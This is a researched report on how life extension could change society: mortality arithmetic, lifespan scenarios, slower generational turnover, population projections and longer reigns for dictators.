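# Life Extension and the Long-Run Future of Society: Turnover of Power, Fairness Between Generations, and Access

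## What is life extension, and how close is it?

Life extension is any treatment that lengthens human life by acting on ageing rather than on one disease. A pill that slowed the decline of the whole body would count, but a cancer drug does not. Rejuvenation is treatment that returns an aged body to a younger state, and people could repeat it as they aged again. Radical life extension would take typical lives well past 120 years. No one has yet achieved any of this in humans.

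Longer lives could affect society as a whole, though much of the debate about them concerns whether they are possible or would be good for the people who live them. Societies rely on ageing and death more than people usually notice. Rulers die in office, professors retire, fortunes pass to heirs, and young people with different opinions replace old ones. If medicine slowed this turnover, the same people could hold power, wealth and jobs for far longer, and those who got treatment early might gain an advantage over those still waiting. Whether these effects would be a nuisance or would permanently change society depends first on how many years medicine adds.

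### Ageing as a rising risk of death

Demographers describe ageing using the hazard of death, the chance that a person dies within the next year. The term "hazard" also applies to other events, such as a president losing office. In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that the hazard of death rises by a constant percentage with each year of adult age. It doubles about every 8 years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*.

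Gompertz's law is m(t) = α × e^(βt), where m is the hazard, t is age in years, and α and β are constants that researchers fit to death records. For US men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives α as 0.000058 and β as 0.085, with a close fit from age 40. The hazard doubles every ln(2) / β years, which is 0.693 / 0.085, or 8.2 years. On this curve, a man's chance of dying within the year is about 1 in 575 at age 40, 1 in 105 at 60, and 1 in 19 at 80.

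The doubling makes life hard to lengthen by ordinary medicine. If doctors halved the risk of death at every adult age, each adult would face the risk of someone eight years younger and would gain about eight years of life. Curing every cancer would add less, because cancer causes well under half of deaths and people who escape one disease of old age soon develop another. To add several decades, a treatment has to change how the risk of death rises with age.

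After age 80, death rates seem to rise more slowly than Gompertz's law predicts, and in extreme old age they may level off. Gompertz noticed this, though errors in the records of very old people may explain part of the slowdown. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, adds that other species follow other patterns, so the eight-year doubling seems specific to humans as they now are.

### Three ways to measure a long life

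Life expectancy is the average number of years a newborn would live if today's death rates never changed. Deaths in childhood lower it sharply, so a society with a life expectancy of 40 can still have many people in their seventies. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age any human reaches. An older column in Scientific American puts the limit at about 120 years, and the oldest person whose age has been verified, Jeanne Calment of France, died in 1997 at 122. Healthy lifespan, or healthspan, is the number of years people live in good health.

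These measures can change separately. Life expectancy has risen while maximum lifespan has not, so deaths now occur within a narrower range of ages, as the physician Peter Attia explains in a commentary on work by the longevity researcher S. Jay Olshansky. Healthy lifespan can lag behind both. Among Americans over 65, more than nine in ten have a chronic condition and roughly four in five have several, according to Centers for Disease Control figures cited by the US health research agency ARPA-H.

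Olshansky and his colleagues concluded in 2024 that large further gains in life expectancy are implausible in this century unless medicine can slow biological ageing. They also wrote that the present limits "are not brick walls". In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now*, a researcher interviewed about the study agreed, and pointed out that records of past deaths cannot show whether a new kind of medicine would break through those limits. The gains from hygiene, vaccines and treating one disease after another seem to be running out, but that does not settle what a treatment for ageing would do.

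### Scenarios A, B and C

No one knows how much such a treatment would add to lifespan, so this report uses three assumed cases, which are not forecasts. Each case uses a different time for the yearly risk of death to double. If a 40-year-old US man's risk starts at 1 in 575 and doubles every eight years, he lives to about 80 on average.

In Scenario A, ageing slows and people gain about ten healthy years. If the man's risk of death doubled every eleven years instead of every eight, he would live to about 90 on average. It is fair to assume the extra years would be healthy, because the death rate from most diseases also climbs exponentially over a wide range of ages, as *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics* notes. One would expect this if a common process lay behind the diseases.

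In scenario B, people have repeatable rejuvenation and typically live to about 160. The treatment could be far from perfect and still achieve this. The man would live to that age on average if each round undid most of the damage since the last one, so that his yearly risk of death doubled only once every forty-odd years.

Scenario C is an ageless population, one whose risk of death no longer rises with age, though people still die of accidents, violence and some diseases. If that risk stays at 1 in 1,000 a year, the average number of further years, E, is 1,000. This follows from E = 1 + 0.999 × E, because a person lives through the coming year and then has a 999 in 1,000 chance of facing the same prospect again. About one person in ten would die within the first century and half within 693 years, while one in seven would still be alive after 2,000.

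| | Hazard of death doubles every | Average age at death of a man who has reached 40 |
|---|---|---|
| US men, 2010–2019 | 8 years | about 80 |
| A: ageing slowed | 11 years | about 90 |
| B: repeatable rejuvenation | 42 years | about 160 |
| C: ageless population, hazard of 1 in 1,000 | never | about 1,040 |

The result for C depends heavily on the hazard chosen. On the fitted curve, 1 in 1,000 is the risk for a man of about 33, an age when much of the danger comes from accidents. Accidents would still kill people after ageing had ended, so lifespans would depend on how careful and peaceful people were. Halving the hazard would double the average lifespan to 2,000 years. But if medicine froze a man's hazard at its level at age 60, he could expect only about 105 more years and would die at around 165, the same lifespan as in scenario B, even though he had stopped ageing.

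### Where the science stands in late 2026

Science reported in March 2026 that no treatment for ageing has ever been rigorously tested and approved. Some medicines do prolong life. In the SELECT trial, the weight-loss drug semaglutide reduced deaths from all causes over about 3.3 years among adults with excess weight and established heart disease (FoundMyFitness, *How AI Could Accelerate Longevity Research*). But the participants were already ill, and the result doesn't show whether the drug slows ageing.

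The gap exists partly because a company that wanted to prove that a drug slows ageing would have to wait decades for its healthy volunteers to fall ill or die. ARPA-H is trying to shorten this wait with a programme called PROSPR, which in February 2026 awarded contracts worth up to $144 million over five years to four academic teams and three biotechnology firms. The teams will search existing health records for the measurements in blood or behaviour that change earliest in people whose health later declines, and use them as stand-ins for long-term health so that a trial can finish in one to three years. Stanford University will build a single healthspan score and test it in a one-year lifestyle trial. A team in San Antonio will run a late-stage trial of semaglutide, rapamycin and an SGLT2 inhibitor (a type of diabetes drug), all of which doctors already prescribe for other purposes.

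The weak point is the reliance on a stand-in, because a blood marker may predict who ages badly without being a cause of it, and a drug could then improve the marker without helping the person. Only long follow-up can show whether the drug helps. PROSPR's target is also healthspan, so complete success would bring something like scenario A, with the first real evidence in the early 2030s.

Cellular reprogramming is a more radical line of research. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for showing that a handful of genes can turn an adult cell back into an embryo-like one. Doing this in a living body is dangerous because a nerve cell, for example, stops working if it loses its identity. Partial reprogramming uses some of the same genes for a limited time to restore youthful features while the cell keeps its identity. In 2020, David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard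 and its collaborators switched on three of the genes in mice with damaged optic nerves, and the animals' nerves regrew and their sight improved.

Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, is now testing the method in people with glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the trial in January 2026. The first injection took place in California in April (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026), and the company announced it on 9 June. A harmless virus carries the three genes into the eye, where they work only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. This switch is a safeguard, because researchers fear that reprogramming could make some cells cancerous (Ledford, *World-first*, 2026).

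The first results, released in October, covered three patients who had received the lowest dose. After 56 days, none had suffered a serious adverse event, according to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*. In two of the three, at least 28% of the points in a standard visual field test had improved by more than 4 decibels. This is thin evidence of benefit, because there were only three patients, all of them knew they had received the treatment, and the test relies on their own responses. The company says it has not established safety or effectiveness, and it has moved on to a dose three times as large.

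Even a clear success would not show that anyone had aged more slowly. Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment* (2026) notes that any later trial of effectiveness will measure glaucoma, and the company's chief scientist told Ledford that whole-body rejuvenation is a hope for "someday". The company began with the eye because it is a small, enclosed organ. Scenario B would need the same method to work safely in the liver, heart, blood vessels and brain, repeatedly in the same person.

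Private investors are betting that it can. Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion, some of it reportedly from Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. Retro Biosciences, in which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has invested $180 million, is valued at $1.8 billion. NewLimit, whose founders include the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, announced in June 2026 that it had raised $435 million, three times PROSPR's five-year budget. It plans to begin a human trial of liver reprogramming in 2027, and its founders originally expected to need more than a decade to get that far. The faster timetable is a sign of progress in the laboratory, but it gives little indication of whether the drugs will work in patients.

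The most optimistic forecasts depend on continued progress rather than one complete treatment. In 2004 the theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" (*How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, The New Yorker, 2025) for the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. A man with 40 years left today would then have more than 40 left next year, and people who reached scenario B might live long enough to see scenario C. De Grey has said that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably alive already. The idea is coherent, but it assumes a rate of progress that nobody has observed, since no drug has yet added even one year of life by acting on ageing.

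Some leaders of AI companies expect their systems to provide that speed. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI might make it possible to double the human lifespan in five to ten years (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). In November 2026 he told investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade. Doctors and the German politician Karl Lauterbach called the cancer timetable impossible (Constantin 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*), and drug executives object that AI cannot skip clinical trials and approvals. Amodei grants in *Machines of Loving Grace* that human experiments often take years or decades, but he expects AI to eventually find ways around many of these delays.

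### What the social effects depend on

The size of the gain in lifespan matters most, and its effects need not grow in proportion. Under scenario A, everyone now in a position of influence would still have a familiar lifespan, extended by about a decade. Under scenario C, a person could outlive the institution that appointed them.

The speed of the change matters nearly as much, and it depends heavily on the kind of treatment. A drug that slows ageing adds years at the end of life. If every 40-year-old began taking one in 2035, there would be few extra survivors until the 2070s, which would leave a generation to adjust pensions, careers and terms of office. Rejuvenation would have an immediate effect. Restoring an 80-year-old man to his condition at 60 would cut his chance of dying within the year from 1 in 19 to 1 in 105, so people in power when the treatment arrived would be much more likely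 to stay alive.

The last variable is how widely the treatment is available, which depends on its price and on who pays. If only a few thousand rich or powerful people had it, national death rates would barely move, but turnover at the top of politics and business would slow dramatically. If everyone had it, it would give the elite no advantage over other people, but the whole population would grow older and larger, and young people would have to wait behind all of their elders to advance, instead of behind a few.

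## How much more slowly would generations replace one another?

If everyone lived longer, newborns would make up a smaller share of the population each year. In a society of constant size where everyone lives exactly L years and the same number of babies are born every year, there are equal numbers of people at every age. Each year the oldest 1/L of the population dies and newborns replace them. That is 1.25% of the population a year if people live to 80, and half that if they live to 160.

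With the same even spread of ages, half of the people now alive are older than L/2, and they will all be dead within L/2 years. If every adult votes from age 18, the median voter's age is halfway between 18 and L. Adults under 40 make up 22/(L − 18) of all adults.

| Everyone lives to | Closest scenario | Yearly turnover | Years until half of those now alive are gone | Median voter's age | Share of adults under 40 |
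|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Today | 1.25% | 40 | 49 | 35% |
| 90 | A | 1.1% | 45 | 54 | 31% |
| 160 | B | 0.625% | 80 | 89 | 15% |
| 1,000 | C | 0.1% | 500 | 509 | 2% |

Scenario A changes little. In scenario B, adults under 40 fall from more than a third of the electorate to less than a sixth, and in scenario C they make up about one in 45 adults.

People in scenario C would not all die on their thousandth birthday. But in any population of constant size, yearly births equal the population divided by the average lifespan, so turnover is still 0.1%. The share of adults under 40 is also still about 2%. However, it would take 693 years, rather than 500, for half of those now alive to die, and the median voter would be about 711 years old.

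These electorates are old by date of birth, but their voters have many years left to live. An 89-year-old in scenario B has 71 years left, while a 49-year-old who will die at 80 has 31. *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging* counted Germans as old once they had fewer than 15 years left on average, rather than from age 65. By that definition, faster gains in life expectancy slowed the ageing of the population up to 2050, though they sped it up when old age began at 65. With the 15-year cutoff, 19% of people are old in the 80-year society and 9% in the 160-year one. Years left are the better measure for pensions and hospitals. For turnover, date of birth matters more, and the median voter in scenario B is 40 years older than today's. The effect on politics would depend on how much people's opinions change as they age.

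The table also leaves out a choice about births. If a society moved from 80-year to 160-year lives and kept the same number of births each year, its population would eventually double. With 1,000-year lives, it would grow to 12.5 times its original size. To keep its population constant, the society would have to cut births by half in the first case and by 92% in the second. Philosophers disagree about whether fewer births are a loss.

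A long-lived society also can't easily use population growth to become young again. *The century ahead*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, points out that all rapidly growing populations are young, because each new generation is larger than the last. But to keep 35% of its adults under 40, an ageless population would have to grow by about 2% a year, doubling roughly every 35 years.

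### Would the world fill up?

In *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, a defence of life extension, More writes that overpopulation has been one of the main objections to it for more than half a century. He replies that population growth depends far more on how many children people have than on how long they live, and he is largely right.

Suppose that nobody dies at all. The population starts at 80 million, with a million people at each year of age up to 80. Women have 1.5 children each on average, at about age 30, and nobody moves in or out. The 50 million people over 30 have already had their children. The 30 million under 30 will have 22.5 million, because 1.5 children per woman is 0.75 per person. Those children will have 16.9 million of their own, and each later generation will be three quarters the size of the one before. The total number of descendants is

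30 million × 0.75 / (1 − 0.75) = 90 million.

The population levels off at 170 million, about 2.1 times its starting size, even though no one dies. Growth is slow, with the population reaching 1.3 times its starting size after 30 years, 1.5 times after 60 and about 1.65 times after 90.

The ceiling is very sensitive to the number of births as it approaches two per woman:

| Births per woman, no deaths | Size after 90 years | Final size |
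|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.5 | 1.65 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.9 | 2.0 times | 8.1 times |
| 2.0 | 2.1 times | No limit |

At exactly two births per woman, the population grows by a million people a year indefinitely. Above two, it grows exponentially. Small differences in fertility would have little effect on population size within a century, but would later determine whether the population became somewhat larger or many times larger.

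This seems to conflict with a calculation by S. Jay Olshansky, whom More quotes. In 2002 Olshansky told the US President's Council on Bioethics that if Americans stopped dying, a birth rate of about 15 per thousand people would double the population in 53 years. He meant this to be reassuring, because the population would still grow more slowly than it did during the baby boom after the Second World War. But as a larger share of the population passes 30, the birth rate per thousand people can stay constant only if each woman has more and more children over her life. If each woman has only 1.5, the birth rate falls and the population doubles only once.

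The weak point is the assumption that people stop having children. If people only postponed their children from 30 to 60, the population would level off at the same size but take twice as long to approach it. But if the treatment restored the fertility of everyone over 30, and each woman in that group had one more child, the final population would be 3.4 times the starting size instead of 2.1. If couples went on having one child every hundred years, the population would never level off and would double roughly every 140 years.

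No one knows what people with centuries of fertile life would choose. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* is optimistic because birth rates fell further than deaths did when fewer children died of malaria, and populations are shrinking in long-lived countries such as Japan, Italy and South Korea. These trends are weak evidence about life extension. Parents may have fewer children when they expect all of them to survive, but a longer old age gives them no such reason. Life extension could also give a second chance to people who had put off having children until it was too late.

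### Projections for Sweden and the world

The most detailed study of a single country is *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010), by Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova, who study the demography of ageing at the University of Chicago. It projects Sweden's 2005 population of 9 million forward 100 years. They explained in *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* that they chose Sweden because its records are unusually detailed and accurate.

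They used the standard cohort-component method, in which the demographer moves each age group forward in time, subtracts the people who die and adds the babies born. Most existing programs suited such long lives badly, so they wrote new software and checked it against traditional methods, according to Fight Aging!'s *There is No Overpopulation*. The Methuselah/SENS foundation, which backs research on defeating ageing, supported the work. More reports these results:

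| Scenario for Sweden | Change in population, 2005–2105 |
|---|---|
| No life extension | Down by a third |
| 10% of people stop ageing at 60 | −28% |
| 10% at first, then one more percentage point a year, with 5% always refusing | −13.5% |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | +22% |

Gavrilov and Gavrilova said in the interview that growth is so modest because Swedish women have fewer than two children on average, so there can be no chain reaction. This is the same arithmetic as in the 1.5-birth society. Growth is also modest because stopping ageing at 60 leaves people with a 60-year-old's risk of death. The median lifespan in this scenario is 134 years for men and 180 for women, which implies that nearly 1% of men and 0.6% of women over 60 still die each year, close to scenario B. Growth would be greater in an ageless population with a young adult's risk of death, and More gives a 47% increase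 if treatment starts at 40.

One of More's figures looks doubtful. He reports the same 22% growth for a scenario in which the risk of death after 60 falls to that of a ten-year-old. Far fewer people would die then than if their risk stayed as it was at 60, so the population should be clearly larger.

The study's baseline is also out of date. It projected that Sweden's population would shrink by a third over the century, but Statistics Sweden's *The future population of Sweden 2017–2070* (2018) put the population at 10 million at the start of 2017 and expected 11 million by 2028. Immigration accounts for most of the difference. *Use of Counterfactual Population Projections for Assessing the Demographic Determinants* reports that immigration added 8.1 people per thousand in 2015, while births minus deaths added 2.4. The study's Swedish figures are useful for comparing scenarios but much less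 useful as forecasts. Gavrilov and Gavrilova did not project the world's population, and said that any answer would depend on assumptions about fertility.

Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015) modeled the whole world in *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*. "Negligible senescence" means that the risk of death hardly rises with age. They used International Futures, a forecasting system that links population to the economy, energy and food. They assumed that treatments would nearly eliminate death from disease, end infertility, and spread to everyone over 20 years, starting as early as 2020.

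Extracts in Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* (2015) put the world population in 2100 at 14.8 billion with life-extension treatments and 10.1 billion without them. The higher figure assumes 1.9 births per woman. It would be 11.6 billion with 1.0 birth per woman and 20 billion with 3.0, according to Pomerleau's *What happens when we defeat aging* (2015).

Aubrey de Grey, whose foundation sponsored this study too, wrote that the population would "only rather modestly" exceed the level expected without treatment. Pomerleau rightly doubted that this was a fair summary. The gap is 4.7 billion people, and at 1.9 births per woman most of the growth would come after 2100, when the projection stops. Hughes and colleagues also warned that undernourishment might become nearly impossible to reduce without new ways of producing food. By Pomerleau's account, the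 choice of fuel affected carbon dioxide levels more than the extra people did. Carbon dioxide would reach about 600 parts per million by 2100 with or without the treatments, and about 800 if the world kept burning a lot of coal.

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then dip to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Much of the remaining growth comes from demographic momentum, which occurs because large generations, born when birth rates were higher, are now reaching the age to have children (Economics Observatory, *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*). More than two-thirds of people already live in countries where fertility is too low for each generation to replace itself.

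Some economists think the UN's forecast is too high. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) put world fertility at 2.24 births per woman and expected it to fall below 2.1 around 2050. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick wrote in August 2026 that humanity is probably below replacement already. In their model of 236 countries since 1950, 219 have their own downward trends and none is levelling off, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

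They expect the world's population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). *新研究* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Red Star News, reports that they project a peak of 9.0 billion and estimate fertility at about 2.2 children per woman or lower. A rate of 2.2 can be below replacement because the threshold is 2.1 only in countries where few girls die before adulthood, and higher elsewhere. It is uncertain exactly when global fertility fell below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde had put it in 2023 in an interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

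Lower fertility weakens the overpopulation objection but doesn't remove it. If the world's 8.2 billion people stopped dying tomorrow and had 1.5 children per woman, the arithmetic above gives about 13.5 billion people in 90 years and 17 billion eventually. The actual figures would be higher, because the world's population is younger than the one in the example. This large, one-time increase would be spread over more than a century, giving governments time to adapt food and energy supplies. The objection would be much stronger if people used their extra fertile years to have more than two children, and fertility trends among people who live to 80 are weak evidence of whether they would.

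Standard projections can't answer this question because they don't include such long lives. Even *Long-term population projections*, which looks beyond 2100, has life expectancy rise no further than 100 years.

### Turnover would fall long before the population aged

A change in death rates affects everyone alive at once, while a change in birth rates works through the population one year's babies at a time. The difference shows up even with ordinary medicine. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* uses a UN projection in which Bulgaria's population falls from 6.9 million in 2021 to 5.5 million by 2050. With Japan's death rates, it would fall only to 6.3 million. If Bulgarians instead began having children at the replacement rate immediately, it would fall to 5.9 million. In at least 28 countries and territories with more than a million people, longer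 lives would limit the decline by 2050 more than higher fertility would.

Rejuvenation would have a far larger effect of this kind. Suppose that a treatment arrived in the 80-year society and raised everyone's lifespan to 160 overnight, while the number of births stayed the same. Deaths would drop from 1.25% of the population a year to zero, and would stay at zero for 80 years, until the people who were 80 on the first day turned 160. The ages of the living would shift much more gradually:

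| Years after the treatment arrives | Deaths per year | Median voter's age | Share of adults under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25%, then none | 49 | 35% |
| 20 | None | 59 | 27% |
| 40 | None | 69 | 22% |
| 80 | 0.625% from now on | 89 | 15% |

The society would take 80 years to reach the 160-year row of the first table, and its population would have doubled by then. With 1,000-year lives and steady births, it would take 920 years to reach the bottom row, so the figures for scenario C describe a distant future. A century after the treatment arrived, the median voter would be 99, compared with an eventual 509.

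Falling births would make young people scarce sooner. In the population with no deaths and 1.5 births per woman, adults under 40 would make up about 7% of all adults after a century, compared with 14% if births held steady. A drug that only slowed ageing would take decades to change either turnover or the age structure.

Rejuvenation would affect people waiting for a post sooner than it would affect the age of the electorate. Twenty years after the treatment arrived, the median voter would be only ten years older, but no one would have left office because of old age.

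## Would dictators rule for longer?

On 3 September 2025, a live microphone picked up a conversation between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin as they walked with Kim Jong Un to the viewing platform of a military parade in Beijing. Xi said that people might soon live to 150. Putin said through a translator that organ transplants could allow humans to achieve "immortality" (Troianovski and Buckley, *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*). Chinese state television was supplying its livestream to foreign news agencies (Global News, 2025), so the remarks soon spread worldwide.

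Organ transplants are unlikely to extend life as Putin hopes, because ageing affects the whole body and a new liver leaves the rest of it old, according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025). But neither Putin nor Xi, both 72 when they spoke, has to leave office soon. Putin rewrote the constitution in 2020 so that he can stay until 2036. Xi has scrapped the term limits that Deng Xiaoping introduced to give China orderly successions, according to the magazine Prospect.

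People who cannot vote their ruler out can still expect his rule to end when he dies. Charlie Chaplin made this point in a speech in *The Great Dictator*, saying that "so long as men die liberty will never perish". Howard (2024) asked in *Forever Leaders* what would happen if dictators stopped dying. If they ruled for centuries, life extension could keep whole countries under governments that would otherwise have ended.

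### How much ageing shortens an average reign

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to measure whether life extension would let dictators rule for longer. He described his results in a podcast interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Sandberg fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to political scientists' databases of national leaders and their ratings of how authoritarian each leader was. Medical researchers use this model to find out what shortens patients' survival. Sandberg used it to study how long rulers stayed in power, counting the loss of power by any route as the equivalent of a patient's death.

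The model has two parts. A baseline curve gives the hazard of losing power after each number of years in office. A multiplier then raises or lowers that hazard according to the ruler's characteristics, such as age:

hazard after t years in office = baseline(t) × e^(b × age)

The data determine the shape of the baseline and the size of b. If b were 0.03, a ruler of 70 would face about two and a half times the risk of a ruler of 40 who had been in office equally long. The natural way to remove ageing from such a model is to hold each ruler's age fixed and calculate how long the reigns would last.

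Sandberg found that rulers who didn't age would stay in power about four years longer on average, compared with a baseline of "something like 12 years or more". The gain is small because relatively few dictators stay in power until they die of old age. Sandberg said most are overthrown by the people around them. A ruler's risk of losing power is high at first, when he has many enemies, and falls as he gets rid of them. Much later it rises slowly again, partly because of ageing.

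If the risk of losing power were the same every year, an average reign of 12 years would mean a risk of about 8.3% a year, and one of 16 years about 6.3%. By this rough calculation from his result, ageing would account for a quarter of the risk, and coups, revolts, wars and elections for the rest.

Sandberg does not seem to have published the model since, so outsiders can't check which leaders he counted as autocrats or how uncertain the four-year figure is. Even if published, the model couldn't give the hazard for a ruler in his 150th year, because its baseline curve extends only as far as the longest reigns on record, which lasted some decades.

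### The ruler nobody can remove

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had listed immortal dictators among his reasons for doubting that society should want to abolish death, found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring. In the discussion below *Against immortality?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022), he wrote that he cared about "not the average case dictator, but the tail". He suggested that perhaps 2% of dictators could work out how to keep firm control of their country for more than 1,000 years, and he did not expect there to be enough data to show this.

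Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that rulers don't age and that each has an 8% chance of removal every year. The average reign is 1/0.08, or 12.5 years, and the chance of lasting 50 years is 0.92^50, about 1.5%. Now suppose that 2% of rulers are far more secure, with only a 0.1% chance of removal every year. Out of every 100 rulers, the ordinary 98 rule for a total of 98 × 12.5 = 1,225 years. The other two rule for an average of 1,000 years each, or 2,000 years in total, which is 62% of all the years of rule.

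| Yearly hazard of the most secure 2% | Their average reign | Their share of all years of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, like everyone else | 12.5 years | 2% |
| 1% | 100 years | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 62% |

It would be hard to tell the last two rows apart using records of mortal rulers. In a database of 200 rulers, 2% is four people. If each of them governed for 30 years and then died of old age, the records would contain 120 years of their rule. With an annual hazard of 1%, there is a 30% chance that none of them would be removed in that time, and with 0.1% the chance is 89%. Four long reigns that ended in death from old age would therefore be consistent with either hazard, even though the average reign without ageing would be ten times longer with the lower one.

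The danger depends heavily on how far medicine extends life. In scenario B, a ruler who took power at 50 and died at 160 could govern for 110 years at most, and the secure 2% would supply no more than about 15% of all years of rule. In scenario C, the risk of death from accidents and violence is already 0.1% a year. If the risk of being removed from power added another 0.1%, the secure rulers would last 500 years on average and supply 45% of the total. They could govern for more years than all other rulers combined only if they did not age and were very hard to depose. Cotton-Barratt similarly would happily press a button that raised life expectancy by 10% or 50%, but would hesitate over one that multiplied it by 100.

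We can only guess whether any ruler could get the hazard down to 0.1%. He would have to survive, on average, a thousand years of ambitious generals, famines, lost wars and new technology, perhaps with AI systems to watch his officers and subjects. Foreign enemies could also remove him. US forces captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and 56 days later a US-Israeli airstrike killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, who was 86 and had ruled since 1989 (Chkhaidze 2026, *After Khamenei and Maduro, Putin knows he could be next*). Matt Brooks, replying to Cotton-Barratt, argued that the same medicine would keep a tyrant's most capable opponents alive, and that they would outnumber him. Lukas Gloor answered that destroying is easier than building, and that a ruler without scruples can imprison or kill his opponents first.

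### Rulers who have already lasted twenty years

The closest thing to evidence about extremely long rule comes from dictators who have governed for decades. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, who were in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among those who ruled for 20 years or more, 31% died in office, the most common way of leaving power. Popular revolts removed 24% and coups 10%. The share who died in office rose to 40% among personalist rulers, who hold power themselves rather than sharing it with a party, royal family or junta, and to 50% among personalist rulers aged 65 or older.

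So Sandberg is right that old age removes few dictators overall, but it removes a large share of the most entrenched ones. This is because, as the political scientist Milan Svolik found, the longer a dictator has been in office, the less likely his inner circle is to depose him. In the Soviet Union, insiders pushed out Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Nikita Khrushchev after nine, but Joseph Stalin died in office after 26 years and Leonid Brezhnev after 18.

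These figures allow a rough estimate of how much ageing shortens the reigns of the most secure rulers. Personalist dictators who had passed both 20 years in power and the age of 65 ruled for 36 years on average, or 16 years beyond the twentieth. That implies about a 6% chance of their rule ending each year. If death accounted for half of that, other people removed these rulers at a rate of about 3% a year, and without ageing they would have lasted another 32 years after the twentieth, for a total of about 52. This probably overstates the rulers' security, because the group contains only men who were still in power at 65. Even so, the gain is plausibly several times Sandberg's average of four years.

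The same estimate helps with a dispute about Stalin, who died in 1953. According to the introduction by Wiblin and Harris, the economist Bryan Caplan gives an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had been able to live on, and Sandberg disagrees. For Stalin to have had an 80% chance of keeping power for the 65 years from 1953 to the interview in 2018, his risk of losing it would have to be about 0.34% a year. At the average ruler's 8%, the chance would be less than half of 1%, and at a long-serving personalist's 3%, it would be about one in eight. Caplan's figure therefore implies that Stalin was about nine times safer than other long-serving personalists. He may well have been safer than most, because he had killed or exiled most of his possible rivals, but nine times is a lot to assume from a single case.

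Sandberg's average may also be out of date. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, presented at a conference in 2025, he tested whether this is because medicine keeps dictators alive for longer, because they have become better at holding on to power, or because they are older when they first take it. The first two explanations fitted the evidence better than the third. If dictators have become less likely to be removed, old age must account for a larger share of their exits, and a treatment for ageing would lengthen reigns by more than a model fitted to the whole post-war period would predict.

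Nyrup's result is also the closest thing to a natural experiment on life extension in politics. Ordinary medicine has already lengthened dictators' lives, and they have spent some of the added years in power. Democracies had the same medicine, but regular elections kept their leaders' average age steady.

### Heirs, courtiers and rebels

All of these estimates remove old age and leave the rest of politics unchanged. But the people around a dictator plan for his death, and they would behave differently if they didn't expect it.

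A dictator's backers would probably become more loyal if he could expect to live much longer. Insiders support a ruler in return for future rewards, such as posts, contracts and protection, and a dying man can't deliver them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) tested this with a new data set on leaders' health. Age alone is a poor guide to when a leader will die, so they looked at chronic illness, treating it as if it struck at random. They found that leaders become more likely to lose power to their opponents as their natural death approaches. *Aging gracefully?* (Tanaka 2018) argues that insiders expect less from supporting a dictator as he ages, and that old dictators hold competitive elections more often to reduce the uncertainty. A dictator who expected to live another century would have less need for such elections.

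Old age threatens a ruler's hold on power both by killing him and by weakening his supporters' loyalty before he dies. Counting only deaths in office misses the second effect. Sandberg's method should capture part of it, because his age term covers every way of losing power.

Life extension would give a dictator's opponents more reason to rebel. Democracies are commonly thought to have fewer civil wars because an opposition that expects to win a later election would rather wait than fight. *Alternation through Death* (2018) extends this explanation to dictatorships, where opponents can wait for the ruler to die, and the wait is shorter if he is old. The paper covered 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that violent rebellion became less likely as a dictator grew older, with no such pattern in democracies. If opponents learned that a dictator would live to 160, they would lose their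 reason to wait.

It is unclear which effect would be stronger. Long-serving dictators fall to popular revolts more than twice as often as to coups, so public impatience could matter more than the gratitude of a dictator's inner circle. But a rebellion that begins because people see no hope in waiting may be no more likely to succeed, so the result could be more civil war under the same rulers.

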